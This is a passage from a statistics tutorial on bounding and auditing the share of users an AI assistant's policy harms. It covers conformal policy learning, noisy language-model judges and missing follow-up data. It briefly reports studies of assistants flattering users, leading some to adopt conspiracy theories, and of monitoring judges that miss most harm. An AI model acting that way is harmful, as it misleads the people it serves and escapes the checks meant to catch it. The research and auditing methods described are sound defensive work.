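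With 300 beginners, the 95% interval for the average effect runs from about 0.10 to 0.30, so the group passes with a margin of zero. In the tutorial's scenario without variation, treating all 2,000 patients as one group would put the lower limit above the 3-point margin in about 88% of trials, assuming good prediction models, whereas the original rule did not approve a policy in any trial.

The third step is deliberately strict, since it counts a group as harmed when the evidence is merely unclear. A team can still find that no policy passes, particularly when effects are close to the margin. Showing that a group with an average gain of 4 points clears a 3-point margin takes about 50,000 users for an 80% chance of success, if their scores are as noisy as the beginners'. But this kind of failure comes from a lack of data, so a larger sample can fix it. Small groups give noisy averages, while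 large ones can hide a subgroup that does worse with the intervention. Even precise averages can't reveal harm to individuals.

In ACTG 175, the tutorial found that patients with low Karnofsky scores, which measure how well people manage daily activities, seemed to do worse on a combination. NIAID reported that, when only AIDS and death counted as events, adding zalcitabine appeared to benefit only patients without earlier HIV treatment, and 57% of the trial's patients had already been treated. An analyst could average the doubly robust scores separately for patients with low Karnofsky scores and for those with earlier treatment, and keep either group on zidovudine alone if the evidence of harm was strong enough.

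The result would still depend on the choice of outcome. *Worst-Case Win Ratios* compares zidovudine plus zalcitabine with zidovudine alone on two laboratory measures after 20 weeks, treating larger increases as better. CD4 counts rose by 19 on average with the combination and fell by 17 without it. Counts of CD8 cells, another type of immune cell, fell by 83 with the combination and by 59 without it. With a margin of zero, the combination would look beneficial for CD4 counts and harmful for CD8 counts.

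## Capping individual harm when only one outcome is observed

Capping individual harm requires knowing the share of users harmed, which averaging doubly robust scores doesn't reveal. Except in the degenerate cases that Kallus identified, even a perfectly randomised trial with unlimited participants can't determine that share.

Suppose a very large trial of intensive coaching finds that 70% of occasional exercisers do well with it and 50% do well with ordinary answers. Each of these three populations would produce exactly that result:

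| Population | Helped | Harmed | Well either way | Unwell either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 20% | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Some harm | 35% | 15% | 35% | 15% |
| Most harm possible | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |

Randomisation lets the trial measure μ1 and μ0 correctly, but the data don't show how the 70% and the 50% overlap. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) describes the problem as having four unknown shares but only three equations. The shares of the two kinds of user who do well with the intervention add up to μ1, the shares of the two kinds who do well on the baseline add up to μ0, and all four shares add up to 1. A fourth equation, such as one that fixes the correlation between the two outcomes, would determine the harm rate.

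### The limits that data can set

Let h be the share harmed among users with features x. The three equations then fix the other shares:

- well either way: μ0 − h
- helped: τ + h
- unwell either way: 1 − μ1 − h

None of the four shares can be negative, so

max(0, −τ(x)) ≤ h(x) ≤ min(μ0(x), 1 − μ1(x)) = γ(x).

The upper limit holds because a harmed user does well on the baseline and badly with the intervention. Harmed users therefore can't outnumber either the users who do well on the baseline or the users who do badly with the intervention.

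Kallus proves that these limits, averaged over all users, are sharp. For every value between them, some population has that harm rate and would produce the same data, so no statistical method can narrow the range without a further assumption. The limits are sharp only if the analyst calculates them separately for every kind of user that the features distinguish. Suppose the trial covered three groups:

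| Group | Share of users | μ0 | μ1 | Average gain τ | Worst-case harm γ | τ/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional exercisers | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Inactive users | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Active users | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 |

An analyst who ignored the groups would find good outcomes for 58.5% of users with intensive mode and 42.5% without it, and could conclude only that the mode harms at most 41.5% of users. Calculating the limit group by group lowers it to 17.5%. In a simulation by Kallus, the possible harm rate ranged from 0 to 50% when features predicted nothing, and the range narrowed to a single value of 25% as they became highly predictive.

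Features can also raise the lower limit. Kallus reanalysed an experiment that offered unemployed people in France standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from private firms. Replacing private with public counselling slightly raised the share back in work within six months. Without features, the results were consistent with this change harming nobody, but including features put both the lower limit and its confidence limit above zero. The change would therefore have left some people unemployed who would have found work with private counselling, though the data can't identify them.

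Inserting predictions of μ0 and μ1 directly into the formula for γ would carry any prediction errors into the estimated upper limit. Kallus instead uses cross-fitted models to predict whether μ0 or 1 − μ1 is smaller for each user, then averages doubly robust scores for the quantities predicted to be smaller. Because γ is defined by the smaller quantity for each user, picking the wrong one can only make the estimate too high, which is safer for a harm cap than making it too low. Apart from sampling error, the estimate therefore remains a valid upper limit as long as either the propensity or the outcome model is right.

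### The best policy under a worst-case cap

A designer can replace the unknown harm rate with its upper bound γ(x) and require E[π(X)γ(X)] ≤ α, where π(x) is the probability of giving the intervention to a user with features x. The policy then meets the cap however the two outcomes are related. The best such policy ranks the groups with a positive average gain τ(x) by the ratio τ(x)/γ(x), which follows from the Neyman-Pearson ranking argument. Scauda and colleagues derived this rule, as did Jin and Egami independently.

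With α = 0.10, the policy in the example begins with the active users, who use 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 of the budget. The inactive users use another 0.015. The remaining 0.075 is enough for half of the occasional exercisers, whom the policy picks at random. The total gain is 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 extra good outcomes per 100 users. Ranking by τ alone would start with the occasional exercisers and use up the budget after two thirds of them, for a gain of about 0.067.

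The active and inactive users have the same worst-case harm for different reasons. Nearly all active users do well with intensive mode, so it can harm only a few of them. Few inactive users do well with ordinary answers, so few could do worse with intensive mode. Worst-case harm is highest where outcomes are hardest to predict, because it reflects uncertainty about who would be harmed as well as actual danger. The occasional exercisers therefore come last, even though intensive mode may harm none of them.

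Assistants often have more than two modes. Scauda and colleagues show that, with binary outcomes, the best policy either leaves users where they are or moves them directly to the option with the best average outcome for their group. In their example with three treatments, the largest available gain raises one group's success rate from 15% to 65%. But this change ranks third when they divide each gain by its worst-case harm. A change from 55% to 95% in the other group ranks first, because at most 5% of people could be harmed by it.

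These rankings cover one decision per user. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends harm control to sequences of decisions, such as those of a coach that revises its plan each week. The method estimates the harm at each logged decision, subtracts a penalty for it from the recorded outcome, and trains a policy on the adjusted data with a standard algorithm. It separately measures how often a policy harms people and how much they lose. The paper proves an upper bound on the harm rate under a condition that limits how many cases lie close to the decision boundary, but the penalty doesn't directly enforce a chosen cap.

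### Assumptions about how the two outcomes are related

The worst case is often hard to believe. Wu and colleagues point out that a group's harm rate reaches its upper limit only if nobody in the group would be well under both options, or nobody would be unwell under both. For example, intensive mode could harm 30% of the occasional exercisers only if all of them would do well under at least one of the two modes.

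If the two outcomes are independent among users with the same features, the harm rate is exactly μ0(1 − μ1). If their correlation is zero or positive, the harm rate is at most μ0(1 − μ1). If experts can defend a higher minimum correlation ρ, the limit falls further, to

μ0(1 − μ1) − ρ√(μ0(1 − μ0)μ1(1 − μ1)),

or to zero if this is negative. The next table applies these limits to the three groups. Gains are extra good outcomes per 100 users.

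| Assumed correlation | Highest possible harm if everyone gets the mode | Best gain with a 10% cap | Best gain with a 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None assumed | 17.5% | 11.0 | 7.7 |
| At least 0 | 9.6% | 16.0 | 9.9 |
| At least 0.1 | 8.0% | 16.0 | 11.2 |

With a 10% cap, a designer who assumes a non-negative correlation can give everyone intensive mode. If the assumption is false, that policy could harm up to 17.5% of users, and no trial could detect the mistake.

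Wu and colleagues consider the assumption mild in medicine, where a patient's general health affects both outcomes in the same direction. It seems less safe for coaching. The same drive that helps some users do well with ordinary answers may lead them to overtrain in intensive mode. If drive is unrecorded and its effect is large enough, the two outcomes could be negatively correlated.

*Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed one of the first methods for learning a policy under a limit on individual harm. According to Jin and Egami, the method assumes a non-negative correlation. Wu and colleagues let users choose between this assumption, a minimum correlation supplied by experts, and the worst case. In their simulations with a 5% cap, treating by average effect harmed about 15% of patients. Their methods cut this to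 around 5%, while the share of good outcomes fell only from 56% to 52%. When they assumed a correlation of at least 0.1 and the true value was zero, harm rose slightly above the cap. They simulated only zero and positive correlations, so these results don't show how badly the methods fail when the correlation is negative.

They also propose a compromise that replaces the highest values of γ(x) with its 90th percentile. They describe this as meeting the cap with 90% probability, but the 90% is a share of users. It undercounts possible harm among the tenth of users with the highest γ(x), so a policy that treats them could exceed the cap in the worst case.

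Wu and colleagues applied their methods to records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter placed in the heart within a day of admission. They counted survival beyond 30 days as a good outcome. They estimated that the doctors' decisions harmed between 5.5% and 7.9% of patients, depending on the assumed correlation. A policy based on average effect would have given catheters to 75% of patients. Capping worst-case harm at 5% reduced this to about 40%, close to the doctors' rate, but the capped policy chose different patients and had a higher predicted survival rate.

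Ben-Michael and colleagues make no assumption about the correlation, but they weight harm instead of capping it. Suppose that harming one user counts as much as helping two. The value of treating a group is then the share helped minus twice the share harmed, or τ − h. Because h is unknown, they choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a reference policy. If the reference is treating nobody, the rule treats a group only when τ/γ is at least 1, which excludes the occasional exercisers. If the reference is the best policy that someone who knew h could choose, the required ratio is only 0.5, and the occasional exercisers get the mode. The choice of reference therefore determines whether half of all users get the mode, and neither rule guarantees a particular harm rate.

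### Conformal policy learning

Jin and Egami's conformal policy learning enforces a worst-case cap without any assumption about the correlation, and the guarantee doesn't depend on accurate models. Conformal methods judge a new case by its rank among held-back cases. In the simplest version, the data come from a trial that gave the intervention to a random half of users. The team uses separate training data to build models of μ1 and μ0, from which it can estimate any user's τ/γ. It then takes four steps:

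1. **Proxy label.** Flag every calibration user who got the intervention and did badly, or who got the baseline and did well. Every harmed user gets a flag, whichever action they received, but so do many others.
2. **Choice of calibration users.** For each kind of user, compare the estimates of 1 − μ1 and μ0. If 1 − μ1 is smaller or the two are equal, keep only those who got the intervention. Otherwise, keep only those who got the baseline.
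3. **p-value.** For a new user, count the flagged users still in the sample whose estimated τ/γ is at least as high as the new user's. Add 1 to this count, and divide by 1 plus the total number of users kept.
4. **Decision.** Give the new user the intervention if the p-value is at most α and the predicted average gain is positive.

Xi and colleagues in effect used the same flag, but they treated each flagged person as harmed and counted both arms of the trial. Jin and Egami use the flag only as an upper limit, and their second step makes that limit much tighter. Among the active users, 5% of those given intensive mode did badly, and 80% of those given ordinary answers did well. In a trial with equal-sized arms, flagging both groups gives a rate of 42.5%. Keeping only the users who got intensive mode gives 5%, the true value of γ.

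Suppose that 199 users remain after the second step, in the same proportions as the three groups, that the models are accurate, and that the numbers of flags match their expected values:

| Group | Users kept | Arm kept | Flagged | p-value for a new user | Decision at α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 40 | Intensive mode | 2 | (1 + 2)/200 = 0.015 | Intensive mode |
| Inactive users | 60 | Ordinary answers | 3 | (1 + 5)/200 = 0.03 | Intensive mode |
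| Occasional exercisers | 99 | Intensive mode | 30 | (1 + 35)/200 = 0.18 | Ordinary answers |

The p-value is roughly the worst-case harm rate of a policy that treats everyone who ranks at least as high as the new user. All the occasional exercisers have the same ratio, so all 30 flags in their group count toward each one's p-value. The designer can break these ties with a small random number for each user. A new occasional exerciser then gets intensive mode if at most 14 of the group's 30 flagged members rank higher, since 14 plus the 5 flags from the other groups gives a p-value of 20/200. About half of new occasional exercisers get intensive mode this way, as under the ideal policy.

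The proof uses a hypothetical observer who knows exactly whom the intervention would harm. The observer ranks the 199 calibration users and the new user, placing those it would harm first, in order of their ratios, and everyone else after them. A coin toss chose each calibration user's action, and every kind of user had the same chance of staying in the sample, so the 200 people are exchangeable. The new user is therefore equally likely to be in any position and has a 10% chance of being among the first 20.

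If the intervention would harm the new user and the policy assigns it anyway, the p-value must be at most 0.10, so at most 19 flagged users have a ratio at least as high as the new user's. Since every harmed user has a flag, at most 19 harmed users are ahead of the new user in the line. That puts the new user among the first 20, which happens with probability at most 10%.

The guarantee holds even if the models are inaccurate, although the ranking gets worse and fewer people benefit. Jin and Egami prove that if the models are accurate and the sample is large, the average outcome approaches the best that any policy can achieve under a worst-case cap.

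### Known and estimated propensities

The guarantee remains exact when a trial uses unequal but known propensities. Suppose the trial gave intensive mode to a quarter of the inactive users and half of the active ones. The second step would then keep 75% of the inactive users, those in the baseline arm, and 50% of the active ones. Jin and Egami correct this imbalance by weighting each person by one over their probability of being kept.

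When users or staff chose the actions, the team has to estimate these probabilities, and the guarantee becomes approximate. Jin and Egami estimate the weights, then adjust them until the weighted calibration sample matches the full sample on both the preliminary weight and the estimated worst-case harm among users who would get the intervention. As the sample grows, any excess over the cap disappears if either the propensity model or the outcome models are right. If the errors in both shrink at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the sample size, the excess shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size. These results assume no hidden confounding.

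Jin and Egami tested this version with a 5% cap. The method kept harm within the cap when at least one of the two kinds of model was correct, but could exceed it by a moderate amount in cases they designed to make both wrong.

### Simulations and a trial of AI persuasion

Jin and Egami's main simulations used a cap of 10% and four kinds of population, with 500 to 2,000 labelled users and 200 runs per setting. They linked the two outcomes so that true harm always equalled the worst case. Conformal policy learning kept average harm close to 10%, even when the models lacked important features. Three other methods went far over the cap:

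- a decision tree that maximised the average outcome and ignored harm
- a rule that estimated γ(x) and trusted the estimates
- the method of Li and colleagues

The decision tree has no harm limit, and the simulations were designed to violate Li and colleagues' assumption about the correlation. The failure of the rule that treated its estimates as exact is more informative, because that rule targeted the same worst-case cap and lacked only the calibration step.

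Jin and Egami also applied their method to data from an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. The control group had a neutral conversation with the same kind of model. The original study found that the persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average and that the effect lasted at least two months. Jin and Egami counted a belief score below 50 after the conversation as a good outcome and set the cap at 2.5%. They used 40% of participants for training and 40% for calibration, which left 667 for testing. The table shows their estimates, with standard errors in percentage points in brackets.

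| Policy | People treated | Worst-case harm | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.92% (1.11) | 27.4% (2.18) |
| Conformal, ranked by τ/γ | 605 | 2.47% (0.94) | 25.4% (2.46) |
| Conformal, ranked by γ to treat the most people | 615 | 2.07% (0.86) | 25.0% (2.31) |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% (0.02) | 10.4% (1.84) |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% (1.89) |

Much of this success comes from the features, which included participants' initial beliefs and a numerical representation of the theory each person described. Without features, the worst-case harm from treating everyone would be about 10%, the share of good outcomes in the control group. The policy that ranked people by τ/γ mainly selected those with firm beliefs. Few of them would have dropped below 50 after a neutral conversation, so few could have lost a good outcome by being treated.

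Compared with treating everyone, that policy withheld the persuasive conversation from 62 people. This led to about 13 fewer good outcomes on net and prevented at most about 10 cases of harm. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much individual harm should count. The estimates are also too imprecise to show that the cap was necessary, since 3.92% is only 1.3 standard errors above 2.5%. The cut-off at 50 also misses some harm. If the AI's arguments pushed someone's belief from 80 to 95, that person would not count as harmed, because both scores are above 50.

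### A guarantee that averages over calibration samples

The 10% in the proof is an average over both new users and all the calibration samples the team might have drawn. But the team draws only one sample and applies the resulting threshold to everyone the policy serves. If that threshold is too lenient, the error persists however many users there are.

The size of this risk follows from the ranking argument. Suppose the cap is 10%, the team keeps 199 calibration users, no two users have the same rank, and true harm equals the flagged rate. Across calibration samples, the policy's harm rate then has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. It exceeds 10% in nearly half of samples and exceeds about 13.7% in one sample in 20. A guarantee on the average harm rate therefore doesn't keep the failure probability η small.

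A binomial calculation like the one in the umbrella algorithm can turn it into a guarantee with a chosen η. With 199 calibration users and η = 0.05, the team would treat a new user only if at most 12 flagged users, rather than 19, ranked as high as that user. In the three-group example, all the active and inactive users would still get intensive mode, but the share of occasional exercisers who get it would fall from half to about a quarter. The gain would drop from about 11 extra good outcomes per 100 users to 8.6.

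## When harm labels are missing, late or wrong

The conformal guarantee holds even when the models are inaccurate, but it depends on knowing which calibration users did well and which did badly. The doubly robust estimates and the umbrella algorithm depend on this too. If the recorded outcomes are wrong, a larger sample makes the estimated harm rate more precise but does not correct the error.

### Where harm labels come from

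Since nobody can observe individual harm, a harm label in practice records a bad outcome or an adverse event. The coaching assistant could get its labels from five sources:

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Whether the user liked an answer | Later harm, and harm the user doesn't notice or even enjoys |
| Complaints | Events that upset someone enough to write in | Users who leave without a word |
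| Clinicians | Health problems found in an examination or a medical record | Users who never see a clinician |
| Automated classifiers | Known patterns, such as a sudden drop in recorded activity | Harm that doesn't follow a known pattern |
| Language-model judges | Signs of harm in a conversation | Whatever happens after the conversation |

Ratings are the cheapest of these to collect and probably the most misleading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude by the risk that they would lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three types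 got thumbs-ups at a higher rate than the baseline.

Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the beliefs when the conversation ended. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues treat their counts as a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The study measures risk in transcripts, not later wellbeing, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Still, a harm cap that relied on thumbs-downs would count many of these conversations as successes.

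Experiments have also found that approval and accuracy can diverge. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to four versions of one assistant. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default. People rated the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, though the quality of the emails they wrote with its help didn't differ significantly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of 500 participants chose a sycophantic assistant over a neutral and a challenging one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

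### What wrong labels do to a harm rate

Two numbers describe how good a label is. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. Together they determine the measured rate:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 1% of users come to harm, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98. Among 10,000 users, it flags 80 of the 100 harmed users and 198 of the 9,900 others. The measured rate is 2.78%, and 71% of the flags are false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the general point that false alarms dominate the error when violations are rare. If the true rate were 0.1%, the same judge would flag 2.08% of users, about 21 times the true rate.

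Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.0278 − 0.02) / 0.78, which is exactly 1%. But the correction is only as good as the figures the team puts into it, and for rare harm a small error in specificity is enough to ruin it:

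| Specificity the team assumes (true value 98%) | Corrected harm rate (true value 1%) |
|---|---|
| 97% | Below zero |
| 97.5% | 0.36% |
| 98% | 1.00% |
| 98.5% | 1.63% |
| 99% | 2.25% |

An error in sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 0.7 instead of 0.8 gives a corrected rate of 1.15%.

Estimating a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point takes human labels for about 3,000 harmless cases. Many validation sets are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to count similar pairs of items in scientific reviews. Its judge was right on 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%, but with so few pairs the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The paper includes this uncertainty in its confidence intervals and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate is below 3.2%. A harm cap of 1%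 would need a better judge or many more human labels.

General agreement with human raters is also weak evidence when harm is rare. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one severity level of the human rating. But if the classifier had wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, most of the 0.076% of conversations it rated severe would be false alarms.

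Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. On one data set it flagged nothing. No correction can recover the true rate from a measured rate of zero, so the absence of flags from a judge this insensitive is not evidence of safety.

### Errors that change with the policy

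A team that has measured its judge's errors may want to reuse the figures for the next version of the assistant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this requires the judge to make the same errors on every model it assesses. A new policy can easily break that assumption. Suppose the old coaching policy did harm through blunt orders to train harder, and the judge learned to recognise them. If the new policy does harm through warm encouragement instead, the judge will tend to miss it.

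| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 1% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Measured rate | 2.78% | 2.76% |
| Rate corrected with the old figures | 1.00% | 0.97% |

Harm has doubled, yet both the measured rate and the corrected rate have fallen slightly. With a cap of 1.5%, the team would approve the new policy, and judging more conversations would only make the team more confident. User ratings have the same weakness if the new version is more flattering. The problem is worse when a company trains the policy against its own harm classifier.

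Comparing the policy with a randomised baseline group only partly corrects for the judge's errors. In the earlier example, the true injury rates are 9% in intensive mode and 5% with ordinary answers, a difference of 4 percentage points. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98 in both groups, the measured rates are 9.0% and 5.9%. Most of the false alarms cancel, but the difference shrinks to 3.1 points, so a policy that breaks a 3.5-point cap would appear to meet it. If sensitivity drops to 0.4 in intensive mode alone, the measured rate there is 5.4%, below the 5.9% for ordinary answers, and the mode appears to prevent injuries.

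### Certifying a policy with a judge and some human labels

Human labels from the policy under test avoid this problem, but they are expensive. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine a small human-labelled set with a large set that only a judge has labelled. Their test has four steps:

1. Run the judge on the human-labelled cases and estimate its sensitivity T and its false-alarm rate F, which is 1 minus its specificity.
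2. Convert the cap α into the rate the judge would report for a policy exactly at the cap: α′ = F + (T − F)α.
3. Run the judge on the large set and record the share it flags.
4. Approve the policy only if that share is below a critical value c, which is lower than α′ to allow for sampling error.

With a failure probability η of 5%, the critical value is

c = α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α²T(1 − T)/n₁ + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/n₀]

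where N is the number of judged cases, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless cases in the human-labelled set. The first term under the root covers sampling noise in the large set. The other two cover uncertainty about the judge.

Suppose the cap is 5% and the team has 10,000 judged users and 1,000 human-labelled users, 30 of whom came to harm. If the judge again has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98, α′ is 5.9% and c is 4.9%. A policy with a true harm rate of 3% then has about an 82% chance of approval. If the team instead ignored the judge and approved the policy when it found at most 38 cases of harm among the 1,000 human labels, the same policy would have about a 94% chance of approval. Using the judge here therefore lowers the chance of approving a policy that meets the cap.

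Feng and colleagues prove when this happens. With a large judged set and a true harm rate r, their test beats direct testing only if

(T − F)² > [α²T(1 − T)/r + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/(1 − r)] / [r(1 − r)].

In the example, the judge's specificity would have to be above about 99.5%. At 99.8%, the chance of approval rises to about 98%. If the judge's sensitivity is 80%, no specificity is high enough for a policy with a true harm rate of 1%.

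Their simulations used a cap of 25%, where false alarms matter less, with 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from the judge. They also tested toxic-comment classifiers and the safety of a small language model's answers. The test kept wrongful approvals at about 5% or below, and it beat direct testing when the judge was good. When the judge's sensitivity was 0.95, the test had a clear advantage at a false-alarm rate of 5% and none at 50%.

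Another method, prediction-powered inference, usually did even better. It starts from the harm rate in the human labels and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's flag rates in the large set and the human-labelled set. In the best-known version, the data determine the multiple. If the judge is useless, the multiple is close to zero and the method does little worse than using the human labels alone. The test in *Noisy but Valid* uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate the harm rate directly. Its advantage is that the team learns how good the judge is.

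The guarantee is approximate, and it is least accurate when the human-labelled set contains few harmful cases, as is normal when harm is rare. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the test approved a classifier that was wrong 41% of the time, although the cap was 30%. Among 25 human-labelled comments, the judge caught all 8 errors but also raised 9 false alarms on the other 17, which put α′ at 67%. The judge flagged 44.7% of the large set, which was below α′, so the classifier passed. The formula also included no uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity, T, because T(1 − T) is zero when T is estimated at 100%. For small samples and rare failures, Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial limits instead.

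### Learning a classifier from noisy labels

Wrong labels also affect policies that learn whom to treat. If doctors wrongly label some users who are suited to coaching as at risk, the umbrella algorithm sets the threshold too high, because those users tend to have high scores. This protects at-risk users but denies the coaching mode to many people who would benefit.

Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, estimate the error rates of the labels from the noisy data themselves. In general this is impossible. If some users labelled as at risk look like suitable users, either the labels are wrong or some at-risk users really do look that way, and the data can't distinguish between the two. The method therefore needs two main assumptions:

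- Label errors don't depend on a user's features once we know the user's true class. Doctors must overlook the same share of at-risk users among the young as among the old.
- The ratio between the feature distributions of the two classes follows a particular exponential formula. This holds, for example, if both distributions are bell curves of the same shape.

It also requires that no feature duplicates the others and that the labels carry enough information about the true classes. An algorithm then alternates between estimating the probability that each user is truly at risk and refitting the model with those probabilities.

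The next table gives average results, in terms of the coaching example, from 500 simulations in which both assumptions held. The cap was 5%, and 5% of the labels in each class were wrong. Yao and colleagues published the earlier method in 2023.

| Method | At-risk users who get the mode | Suitable users who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the label errors | 1.1% | 53.4% |
| Earlier method, error rates known | 2.7% | 39.8% |
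| Earlier method, only bounds on error rates known | 1.0% | 56.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, error rates unknown | 5.1% | 27.8% |

The new method includes far more suitable users partly because it is set to meet the cap with no safety margin. An average of 5.1% means many individual classifiers exceeded 5%. The guarantee is only that any excess shrinks as the sample grows, and even this depends on the assumptions. When the features had heavier tails than bell curves, the average was 6.2% with 1,000 users in each labelled class and still 6.0% with 5,000. Combining the method's estimates with the umbrella algorithm is better for a harm cap because, as Zhang and colleagues note, it gives a guarantee with a failure probability that the team can choose.

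Ignoring label errors isn't always the cautious choice. In one simulation with three classes, it led to an error rate of 16% in a class capped at 12%.

### Users who don't respond

Harm labels are often missing. Suppose 1,000 users get intensive mode and the team surveys them three months later, when 400 have stopped using the app.

| Group | Users | Replies | Harmed, among replies | Weight per reply | Estimated number harmed |
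|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still using the app | 600 | 480 | 24 | 1.25 | 30 |
| Stopped using it | 400 | 80 | 12 | 5 | 60 |

Among the 560 people who replied, 6.4% were harmed. But people who stopped using the app were less likely to reply and more likely to be harmed. Inverse weighting also corrects for this. Each reply is weighted by one over the chance of a reply in its group, which gives an estimate of 90 harmed users, or 9%. In an estimate from logs, the weight is one over the product of the propensity and the chance of a reply. With a propensity of 0.5 and a reply chance of 0.2, each reply counts ten times.

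Weighting works if harmed and unharmed users with the same recorded features and action were equally likely to reply. A user with a serious injury may be less likely to answer a coaching app's survey, or more likely to answer in anger, and the replies alone don't show which. Without any assumption about the 440 missing users, anywhere from none to all of them could have been harmed, so the harm rate is between 3.6% and 47.6%.

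A range this wide rarely settles the decision, but the team can calculate how much the missing users' harm rate would have to differ to change it. If their rate is twice that of the people in the same group who replied, the overall rate is 14.4%. The policy fails a 10% cap once the missing users' rate is about 1.2 times that of those who replied. This margin is too small to rely on, so the team should telephone a random sample of the people who didn't reply. It would learn more from reaching most of a sample of 100 than from sending thousands more survey invitations.

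### Setting the follow-up window

Harm that takes months to appear is missing from early data even if everybody responds. Suppose 4% of users are injured within 90 days, at a steady pace, and 10,000 users join evenly over 180 days. On day 180, the records show 200 injuries among the 5,000 users who joined in the first half. The other 5,000 joined 45 days ago on average, so the records show only about 100 injuries among them. Dividing all 300 injuries by 10,000 gives 3%, a quarter too low. The simplest solution is to count only users whose 90 days are over. Survival analysis can also use the incomplete records, if users who joined recently face the same risks as earlier ones.

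A longer window catches more harm, but more users drop out and the decision comes later, perhaps after the company has replaced the model. To choose a window, the team can follow an early group of users for as long as harm could plausibly take to appear. If 80% of the injuries in the first year happen within three months, the team could use a three-month window and turn a yearly cap of 5% into a three-month cap of 4%. This conversion fails if a new policy changes when injuries happen. A gentler training plan might only postpone injuries from the second month to the fifth, but it would seem to prevent them if the team only looked at the first three months. The team therefore needs to keep following some users of each new policy for the full year, and to withdraw approval if late harm exceeds the allowance.

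The follow-up window should start when the assistant offers the mode, and it should be the same length for the baseline group. Follow-up must continue after a user quits. If it ends with the user's last session, a policy that drives harmed people away will appear to have a low harm rate.

### Auditing each new policy

A team can use a judge without trusting error rates from an earlier policy if it collects new human labels for each policy:

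1. Fix the definition of harm, the window and the cap, then release the policy to a limited number of users.
2. When their windows are over, run the judge on all of them and separate the flagged users from the rest.
3. Draw a random sample from each group. Human reviewers contact these users and label them without knowing what the judge decided.
4. Multiply the harm rate in each sample by that group's share of all users, and add the two results.
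5. Compute an upper confidence limit. Raise it to allow for sampled users whom the reviewers couldn't reach, either by counting them all as harmed or by assuming a stated multiple of the rate among similar users.
6. Approve the policy only if the final limit is below the cap.

This procedure would have caught the policy that doubled harm while the measured rate fell. Among 10,000 of its users, the judge flags 276, and reviewers who check all of them find 80 harmed. They also check 2,000 of the 9,724 unflagged users and find about 25 harmed, or 1.25%. The estimated harm rate is 0.8% + 0.9724 × 1.25%, or about 2.0%, with an upper 95% limit of about 2.5%, whereas the old correction gave 0.97%. If the reviewers can't reach 20 of the 2,000 unflagged users, counting them all as harmed raises the limit by roughly one percentage point.

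A plain random sample of 2,276 users would have given an upper limit of about 2.6%, so a judge that misses 60% of harm saves hardly any human work. A judge that misses less harm saves more work, because it leaves fewer harmed users in the large unflagged group.

Human labels have errors too. Feng and colleagues warn that any bias in the labels carries over to the certificate based on them, and that people often disagree about safety. If two reviewers label some of the same users, we can measure how often they disagree, but we can't detect the harms they both miss. A reviewer who reads only the transcript may approve of flattering advice the user enjoyed, so reviewers should also see what happened to the user afterwards.

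The audit's sample of unflagged users must meet the same minimum sizes as a trial that counts rare harms directly, so the sample's size also limits how strict a cap the audit can support.

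## When users and data are not independent draws from one population

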